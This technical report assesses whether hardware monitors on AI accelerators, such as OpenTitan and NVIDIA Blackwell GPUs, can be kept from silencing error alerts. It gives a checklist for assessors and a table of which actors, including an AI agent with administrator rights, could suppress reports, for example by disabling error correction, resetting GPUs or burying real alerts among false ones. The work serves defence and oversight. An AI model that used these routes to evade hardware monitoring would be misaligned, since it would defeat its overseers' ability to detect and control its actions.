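The analysis also has to cover more than mask settings, because software can block an alert without influencing any mask, by filling the queue to the monitor or stopping the clock. Some software influence on alerts is legitimate. For example, a driver that makes a forbidden memory access should cause an alert. Engineers have to list such exceptions by hand, and each one could hide a mistake.

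### Fault injection

Both kinds of analysis normally assume that the circuit works as designed. In fault injection, testers deliberately cause faults in it, in simulation or on a finished chip, and check whether the alert still arrives. In simulation, they can flip any bit at any moment and see everything that follows. Tests on a finished chip, such as disturbing its power supply, include physical effects that a simulator leaves out, but reveal much less of what happens inside.

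Random fault injection can miss many bit flips that would silence an alert. If 3,000 random flips all fail to silence it, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.1 per cent of such flips would do so. But a block with 10,000 bits, tested over 1,000 cycles, has 10 million possible flips, so nearly 10,000 could still silence the alert, and an attacker with precise equipment may need only one.

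*Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Single Event Upsets in a RISC-V Core* (2024) works backward from a property, using a model checker to find every single-bit flip that might violate it. In the toy alert with both bits at 1, a flip of the enable bit silences the alert until a reset, and a flip of the pending bit can lose one alert. A flip of the lock bit does nothing unless software then disables the alert. OpenTitan keeps a second, inverted copy of each enable bit because a single flip could otherwise silence an alert.

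Searching only for single bit flips can also miss failures. *Evaluating Hardware Reliability in the presence of Soft Errors*, a University of Southampton thesis, found that two flips that have no effect on their own can together cause a system failure. A block with 10,000 bits has about 50 million possible pairs in every clock cycle.

### What OpenTitan has published

OpenTitan publishes more of this evidence than most chip projects. Its *alert handler testplan* includes tests that put invalid signals on wire pairs, withhold answers to pings, stop clocks and corrupt the stored copies of settings. The tests also write random values to the registers and check that locked settings don't change.

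The plan lists 21 countermeasures against tampering and names a test for 20 of them. The exception is the escalation receivers' response when pings stop arriving, which protects the chip if the alert handler itself fails. The receivers are outside the alert handler, and the project tests them in a separate environment. It may have tested this response there, but an assessor should still ask for the result.

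OpenTitan's *ALERT_HANDLER DV document* sets goals for formal proof of the bus protocol, the senders and receivers at each end of the alert and escalation lines, and the escalation and ping timers. The goals omit the circuits that apply the enable bits, sort alerts into classes and count them, although masking happens there. To check the route as a whole, the document relies on simulation, which compares each of the circuit's responses with a separate model's prediction. Meeting all the goals would therefore not prove the non-silencing property.

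In simulation results from 28 July, published in *alert handler* (2026) by lowRISC, the non-profit company that hosts OpenTitan, 24 of 26 tests passed, with one run each. The two failures were a test of unanswered pings and a stress test with random resets. Both tests had also failed in lowRISC's *alert handler* results for 4 January 2026, which repeated most tests between 20 and 50 times. The ping test failed all 50 runs, and the stress test failed 20 of 50.

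In the January log, the ping test failed because the circuit recorded an alert about its own wiring that the model hadn't predicted, which is better than missing one. But in one of the 50 runs that interfered with wire pairs, the circuit didn't raise an interrupt that the model had predicted after interference with an escalation line. lowRISC does not say whether the circuit or the test was wrong. The same test passed in July, but a test that fails two runs in 50, as this one did in January, passes a single run 96 per cent of the time.

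### Why full line coverage proves little

Coverage measures how much of a design the tests have exercised. OpenTitan (2024) gives figures for a much larger set of runs than the July 2026 set.

| Coverage | What it counts | August 2024, 827 runs | July 2026, 26 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | Lines of source code that ran | 99.99% | 99.66% |
| Condition | True-or-false combinations within expressions | 98.70% | 91.60% |
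| State machine | States and the steps between them | 100% | 74.19% |
| Functional | Situations that engineers listed in advance | 99.32% | 77.53% |

Cutting the number of runs by 97 per cent barely changed line coverage, but functional coverage fell by 22 percentage points. The drop probably reflects the shorter test rather than a worse design. Line coverage is therefore nearly complete long before the tests have reached most of the interesting situations.

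Even 100 per cent line coverage would not prove the property. Suppose a designer forgot the lock check in the toy alert. A test that enables the alert, locks it, causes an event and checks that the alert arrives would run every line and pass, yet software could still disable the alert. Coverage measures only the lines that exist, so it would not reveal the missing check. In results from 2024, OpenTitan had full line coverage of the alert sender and receiver, but two of 80 runs failed, and the errors included a failed check on the ping handshake.

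A test may end before its checks finish. Chen, in *[dv/alert_handler] alert_handler esc assertions missing cov*, repaired a fault-injection test that reset the circuit too soon for some of its assertions to complete. Coverage percentages also depend on which cases engineers exclude. OpenTitan shows full condition coverage for the registers that assign alerts to classes after excluding a case marked as unreachable, in which a write arrives while the two stored copies disagree. Such exclusions normally assume an undisturbed circuit, so an assessor worried about physical attacks should review them again.

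### A test record is not a test error

A finished chip also needs testing, and RERI's error records provide a way to do it. Software fills in a record as if an error had occurred and starts a countdown. When the count reaches zero, the hardware marks the record as valid and sends the signal for that class of error.

A test record checks everything that happens after an error is recorded, including the signal, the monitor's response and any message to an operator. The RISC-V specification warns that the test doesn't put an error into the hardware and isn't meant to verify it, so a chip with a broken memory error detector would pass. The specification also doesn't say that error recording must be switched on for the test to work, so on some chips a test record might get through with recording off, while real errors go unrecorded.

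A further test is to create a real error for the detector to catch. For memory, a test circuit can flip two bits of a stored word without updating its check bits, then read the word. The monitor should receive a report of an uncorrectable error at the right address. With the usual error-correcting codes, detection depends on which bits flipped and not on the data, so 2,556 reads would test every possible pair of flips in a 72-bit word. At a microsecond each, the reads would take under 3 milliseconds.

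RISC-V adds that nobody should be able to use such a circuit to inject errors maliciously. Only the monitor should be able to start it, and only on a region of memory that holds no customer data. The monitor should also keep its own list of planned tests rather than rely on a "test" label in the error record, because an intruder might attach that label to real errors.

### Percentages from car safety

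Car makers have a standard way of scoring hardware, and chip makers may offer the scores as evidence. The standard, ISO 26262, sets integrity levels from A to D, with D the strictest, and has one measure for faults that cause harm directly and another for faults that stay hidden:

single-point fault metric = 1 − (rate of directly harmful faults ÷ rate of all faults)

latent-fault metric = 1 − (rate of hidden faults ÷ rate of all faults that are not directly harmful)

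A fault is directly harmful if no safeguard covers it or if it gets past every safeguard. A hidden, or latent, fault typically disables a safeguard without anyone noticing and does harm only when something else fails. Most faults in an alert path are latent, because a dead alert line does no damage until there is something to report. Pings improve the latent-fault score by exposing dead lines early.

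Suppose a chip has 1,000 faults per billion hours of use. If 8 of them are directly harmful, the single-point score is 99.2 per cent. If another 80 stay hidden, the latent-fault score is 1 − 80/992, or 91.9 per cent. Level D requires 99 and 90 per cent, so the chip meets both targets.

Suppose the driver can mask every alert by writing to one register bit. Random faults might flip that bit 0.001 times per billion hours, which is too rare to change either score noticeably. Both measures weight each fault by how often it happens naturally, so the chip scores 99.2 and 91.9 per cent whether or not the driver can write to the bit. But an attacker chooses a fault because it works, even if it rarely happens naturally.

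The same problem affects the safeguards behind the scores. Abella and colleagues describe a common arrangement for level D, in which two identical processor cores run the same software, one slightly behind the other. A power disturbance that hits both cores at once causes different errors in each, and a comparison detects them. Hostile software running on both cores produces no difference, so the comparison misses it. The scores are still useful for showing that an alert path will survive ordinary wear, but they need to be accompanied by a proof or test that the monitor cannot be silenced.

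### What a proof of the design leaves out

A proof applies to the circuit's source code, which goes through several more steps before it becomes a finished chip. Design software converts the code into gates and removes whatever looks redundant, so it may merge two counters that always agree unless engineers prevent it. The merged circuit would pass the usual check that the gates match the code, because it behaves identically as long as nothing goes wrong, but it would have lost its protection against disturbances. Engineers also add test circuits that can write to registers in the factory, and someone has to show that these no longer work in the finished product. A factory could make further changes, including adding hardware trojans, which are hard to find under a microscope.

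The proof also treats every signal as a 0 or a 1 and assumes a regular clock. If the voltage is too low, a register may keep its old value when it should change, or settle late. Paired wires and duplicate counters can detect some of these effects, but measuring how well they work requires tests on silicon over a range of voltages, temperatures and clock speeds.

A proof also doesn't cover physical tampering by the chip's owner. O'Gara and colleagues expect AI developers and governments to be strongly motivated to tamper, because secretly evading an agreement could bring large economic or military advantages. They suggest routine audits against standards modelled on FIPS, the US government's standards for equipment such as cryptographic modules, and adapted to AI hardware. They also mention defences that deactivate the chip or delete its data. A monitor should send its records elsewhere before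 either happens.

A firmware update can invalidate a proof even if the circuit doesn't change. The proof of the toy alert assumes that both bits start at 1, and on a real chip the firmware has to set them. Engineers can avoid redoing the whole proof for each update by proving once that a circuit starting in that state stays safe, whatever software runs later. They then only have to check that each new firmware version sets the bits correctly, and the chip can attest to the locked values after every reset. This works only if later updates can't change the settings another way.

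### An assessor's checklist

An assessor who receives everything described below should also give an independent team the access that the worst expected actor would have, and ask that team to hide a known, deliberately created error.

| Item | Evidence to request | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | A written property that names the actors, their interfaces, the limit N and all assumptions | "Tamperproof", with no actor or time limit |
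| Ways to silence an alert | Every setting, clock, reset and queue that can stop an alert, and who controls each | The register manual contains a relevant setting that the list omits |
| Formal proof | The tool's result for each property, with proof that alerts can occur in the model | A proof of separate parts only, a limited number of cycles, or an assumption that nobody changes the mask |
| Information flow | Results for masks, locks, clocks and resets, with a reason for every exception | Exceptions that nobody can explain |
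| Simulation | Repeated runs, an explanation of each failure, and the list of exclusions | Line coverage offered as proof, or a test that has failed for months |
| Detectors | Real errors created in front of each detector on a finished chip | Test records only |
| Fault injection | Chosen single and double faults, repeated after conversion to gates and on silicon | Random flips in the source code only, or car-safety percentages alone |
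| Start-up | Attested settings after every kind of reset | An alert that is unlocked, or locked while disabled |
| Manufacture | Evidence that the finished chip keeps its duplicate circuits, with inspection of sample chips | The maker chose the samples |
| Physical tampering | Attack tests by an independent laboratory, and regular audits of installed chips | Tests that assume a cooperative owner |
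| Updates | A repeat of the start-up check for each firmware version in use | Evidence for a version that the chips no longer run |

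## Assessing NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs

NVIDIA does not publish most of the evidence on that checklist, but its manuals contain enough detail to fill in much of the table of actors and stages. This assessment covers the Blackwell generation and, where possible, the DGX B300, an NVIDIA server with eight Blackwell GPUs.

The documents vary in age, and not all of them describe Blackwell. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* covers the B300 but is undated. Gu and colleagues' account of the GPU's internal processors dates from July 2025 and describes the older H100. NVIDIA's *Xid Errors*, a list of error messages, dates from September 2024. NVIDIA's *GPU Debug Guidelines*, dated 9 September 2026, tells operators how to respond to those messages. It still labels two important messages "A100 only", referring to a chip from 2020, although NVIDIA's *Overview* of memory-error features lists the feature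 behind them for Blackwell too.

### Xid messages

The driver writes Xid messages to the host's kernel log, each with a number whose meaning stays the same across driver versions. A typical message gives the GPU's PCIe address, the number and a short description, such as "79, GPU has fallen off the bus".

An Xid number often isn't enough to identify the cause of an error. NVIDIA lists seven possible causes of Xid errors, including faulty hardware, overheating and a mistake in the user's program. It lists only faulty hardware for Xid 48, an uncorrectable memory error, but five causes for Xid 79 and all seven for Xid 13, a general fault while running a program.

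In a cloud data centre, the kernel log may belong to the customer. According to Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot GPU VMs*, customers install the driver in their own virtual machines, where Xid messages are logged. Bhimanadhuni, Maddukuri and colleagues complain in *OCP GPU & Accelerator RAS Requirements* that cloud companies can't use reports of catastrophic GPU errors because only the customer's virtual machine receives them. A safety monitor meant to watch the customer's software may therefore send its alerts only to that software.

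### One memory error and one lost GPU

Suppose two bits flip in a word of GPU memory that a program is about to read. The steps marked (H) depend on host software.

1. The error-correcting code detects the damage and cannot repair it.
2. The GPU contains the error, so that it affects only the program using the data.
3. The GPU notifies the driver. (H)
4. The driver writes Xid 94, which means a contained error, to the kernel log. (H)
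5. The driver takes the damaged page out of use and writes Xid 63 when the system has recorded that the memory needs a spare row. (H)
6. A program on the host forwards the log to the operator. (H)
7. The operator restarts the affected program and later resets the GPU, using a tool that works through the driver. (H)

Only the first two steps are independent of the host. Some failures in this process have their own messages. Xid 64 means that the system could not record the need for a spare row, and NVIDIA tells operators to reboot the server immediately. Xid 95 means that the GPU did not contain the error. Bhimanadhuni and colleagues note that an uncontained error sometimes leaves the GPU in a bad state that the operating system does not detect, so the in-band path can fail even when nobody interferes.

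A loss of contact depends on the host even more:

1. The link to the host fails, or the GPU stops responding.
2. The driver tries to reach the GPU and gets no answer. (H)
3. The driver writes Xid 79 to the kernel log. (H)
4. A program on the host forwards the log to the operator. (H)
5. The operator moves work off the server and collects evidence with a script that comes with the driver. (H)

The driver can log an Xid 79 only while it is running. However, when a GPU fails, another GPU connected to it by NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs, may report an error because the link has gone down. In racks where NVLink connects GPUs in different servers, that report could reach a host that the intruder does not control.

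### The processors inside the GPU

When an H100 starts, a small security processor called the FSP boots early and checks the firmware that loads after it. The driver sends the FSP the firmware for the control processor, the GSP, and the FSP starts that firmware only if it has a valid NVIDIA signature. The host therefore supplies the firmware but can't get an altered version to run.

It is less clear which processor produces the GPU's attestation report. According to NVIDIA's patents, it is another security processor, the SEC2, but according to a presentation, it is the FSP. Gu and colleagues could not determine which is right, but both processors are inside the part of the GPU that users have to trust anyway.

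Gu and colleagues also found that the GSP communicates only with the NVIDIA driver. An alert sent through the GSP therefore goes straight to host software, however well NVIDIA protects the GSP's firmware.

Blackwell may have an alternative. NVIDIA's *Known Issues*, which covers GB200 systems, describes a rare fault in which communication with firmware called the Management Services Engine fails to start after a GPU reset. The name suggests a role in out-of-band management. If this firmware can read error records without the GSP, Blackwell already has part of an independent alert path.

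### The route through the baseboard

Eight-GPU servers usually hold their GPUs on a separate baseboard with its own management controller. DMTF's *GPU Profile Use Cases* describes how the server's service processor manages this controller through Redfish, a standard web interface for managing servers. A reading can therefore travel from the GPU to the management network through the baseboard's controller and the service processor, bypassing the host's processor.

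The Open Compute Project, through which companies share designs for data-centre hardware, has published specifications for this route. The two discussed here are undated and labelled version 0.5, so later versions may differ. In *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces*, Blocker, Bodner and colleagues require temperature, power and health readings at a minimum, and expect sensor readings to be available every second. They also require accelerators to answer attestation requests from the service processor, which would let a monitor check the GPU's firmware without the host's help. Bhimanadhuni and colleagues want complete error records sent over Redfish in CPER, the format that server firmware already uses.

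Companies already use parts of this work. Google has published service-processor code that uses the project's message format to query NVIDIA GPUs for their power limits, clock speeds and identity.

According to an undated support note from DataON, a server maker, built-in firmware can report the GPU's temperature, power and serial number without help from the host. It can report how busy the GPU is only after the host's driver has started the firmware that manages the GPU's resources.

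| Out-of-band reading | Public evidence | Does it need the host's driver? |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and power | The B300 guide and DataON's note | No |
| How busy the GPU is | DataON's note | Yes |
| Firmware measurements | Required by the Open Compute Project | Not publicly documented for the B300 |
| Memory-error counts | Expected by the Open Compute Project, but absent from the B300 guide | Not publicly documented |
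| Complete error records | Proposed by the Open Compute Project | Not publicly documented |

The B300 may well report memory errors out-of-band. Cray's controllers could read the error totals of earlier NVIDIA GPUs this way. NVIDIA's *Collateral References* also lists catalogues of its reliability features and telemetry, but gives only their document numbers on NVOnline, the company's partner portal.

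Bhimanadhuni and colleagues warn that when an uncontained memory error disables a GPU, the loss is usually undetectable out-of-band because the error also affects the GPU's small processors. A service processor could raise an alert when a GPU stops responding. But DataON advises operators to filter out warnings about failed activity queries, since every restart produces them. An intruder who stopped the driver would produce the same warnings, so the filter should apply only during planned restarts.

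The route is also less separate from the host than it appears. Host software on the B300 can reach the service processor over an internal network connection. The Redfish interface that reads sensors can also change the service processor's accounts, restart it and install firmware, including older versions if an administrator overrides the usual check. These functions require a login, which neither the host nor an AI agent administering it should have. NVIDIA has blocked some remote restarts of the baseboard's controller for security reasons.

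### The filled table

The table below covers an uncorrectable memory error that the GPU reports in-band, with confidential computing off. "Protected" means the actor has no known way to stop the report at that stage. "Exposed" means the stage depends on something the actor controls. "Not publicly documented" means public evidence doesn't establish which of the two applies.

| Actor | Detection | Recording | Signalling | Handling |
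|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model code | Protected | Not publicly documented | Not publicly documented | Exposed |
| Hostile model code | Protected | Not publicly documented | Not publicly documented | Exposed |
| Compromised driver | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| AI agent or person with administrator rights | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Altered firmware | Not publicly documented | Not publicly documented | Exposed | Not publicly documented |
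| Owner with physical access | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |

Fifteen cells are exposed, seven are undocumented and two are protected.

Model code can't turn off error correction, because that requires administrator rights. On GPUs that support the change, an administrator can turn it off with NVIDIA's command-line tool. The change takes effect at the next restart, and the tool then shows that error correction is off. If the B300 doesn't allow this change, the detection cells for the driver and the administrator would change to "undocumented".

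NVIDIA has not published how many errors the GPU can record before it loses some, so a burst of errors from a program might or might not crowd out an earlier one. An administrator can reset the GPU, which clears its hardware state. At the handling stage, model code can hide a real alert among false ones, because ordinary programming mistakes also produce Xid messages. Sorting messages by Xid number and program would make this much harder.

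The row for altered firmware covers the case where someone has already defeated the signature check. Firmware on the GSP could then withhold messages from the driver, but it is unknown how much control it has over the detectors and error records. An owner can install any software on the host, and so has all of an administrator's powers and can also disconnect the GPU.

An undocumented cell may still be well protected, and injecting errors is one way to find out. Bhimanadhuni and colleagues require suppliers to let customers inject errors through Redfish, whatever operating system the host runs. An assessor could inject an uncorrectable memory error while the driver is not running and check whether the service processor reports it.

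Production cards would stay locked against such tests. The customer needs the supplier's signed permission to unlock one, much as they would to open a debug port. The permission may come with a complete set of replacement firmware. The assessor would then have to show that the result also applies to the production version. Reinstalling production firmware is the only way to lock the card again.

### AMD and Google

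AMD's accelerators have a similar in-band path. According to AMD's *Reliability, availability, serviceability (RAS)*, the hardware logs corrected errors, and software reads the counts through files that the Linux driver provides. The Linux documentation is more open about what host software can switch off or erase on AMD's chips than NVIDIA's manuals are about NVIDIA's. This makes it easier to identify which parts of AMD's monitoring are exposed, but it is not evidence that AMD's chips are less secure.

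Google designs both its TPUs and the servers around them, so it could redesign the whole alert path without waiting for a GPU supplier.

### The smallest changes

Firmware and settings could protect ten of the fifteen exposed cells, and one would need new silicon.

| Change | Type | Exposed cells it would protect |
|---|---|---|
| Keep error correction on unless the GPU receives signed permission to turn it off | Firmware | Detection, for the driver and administrator |
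| Send each uncorrectable error to the baseboard's controller before the driver can reset the GPU | Firmware | Recording and signalling, for the driver and administrator |
| Forward these errors to an outside log, and let a monitor respond through a service processor that the host can't administer | Firmware and settings | Handling, for both kinds of model code, the driver and the administrator |
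| Copy error records to the baseboard through a fixed circuit that bypasses the GPU's firmware | New silicon | Signalling, for altered firmware |

The second change can be made in firmware only if the processor that answers out-of-band queries can read error records without the driver. Otherwise, it too requires new silicon. If the fixed circuit had its own clock and power supply, it might also report the uncontained errors that disable the GPU's small processors.

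The owner's four cells would remain. A sealed enclosure like FlexHEG's would make tampering harder, but an owner could still unplug the server. Signing and numbering alerts would at least reveal forged or missing ones.

Only NVIDIA can change the GPU's firmware, but operators can start on the third change by restricting access to the service processor and sending its event log to a machine the host can't control.
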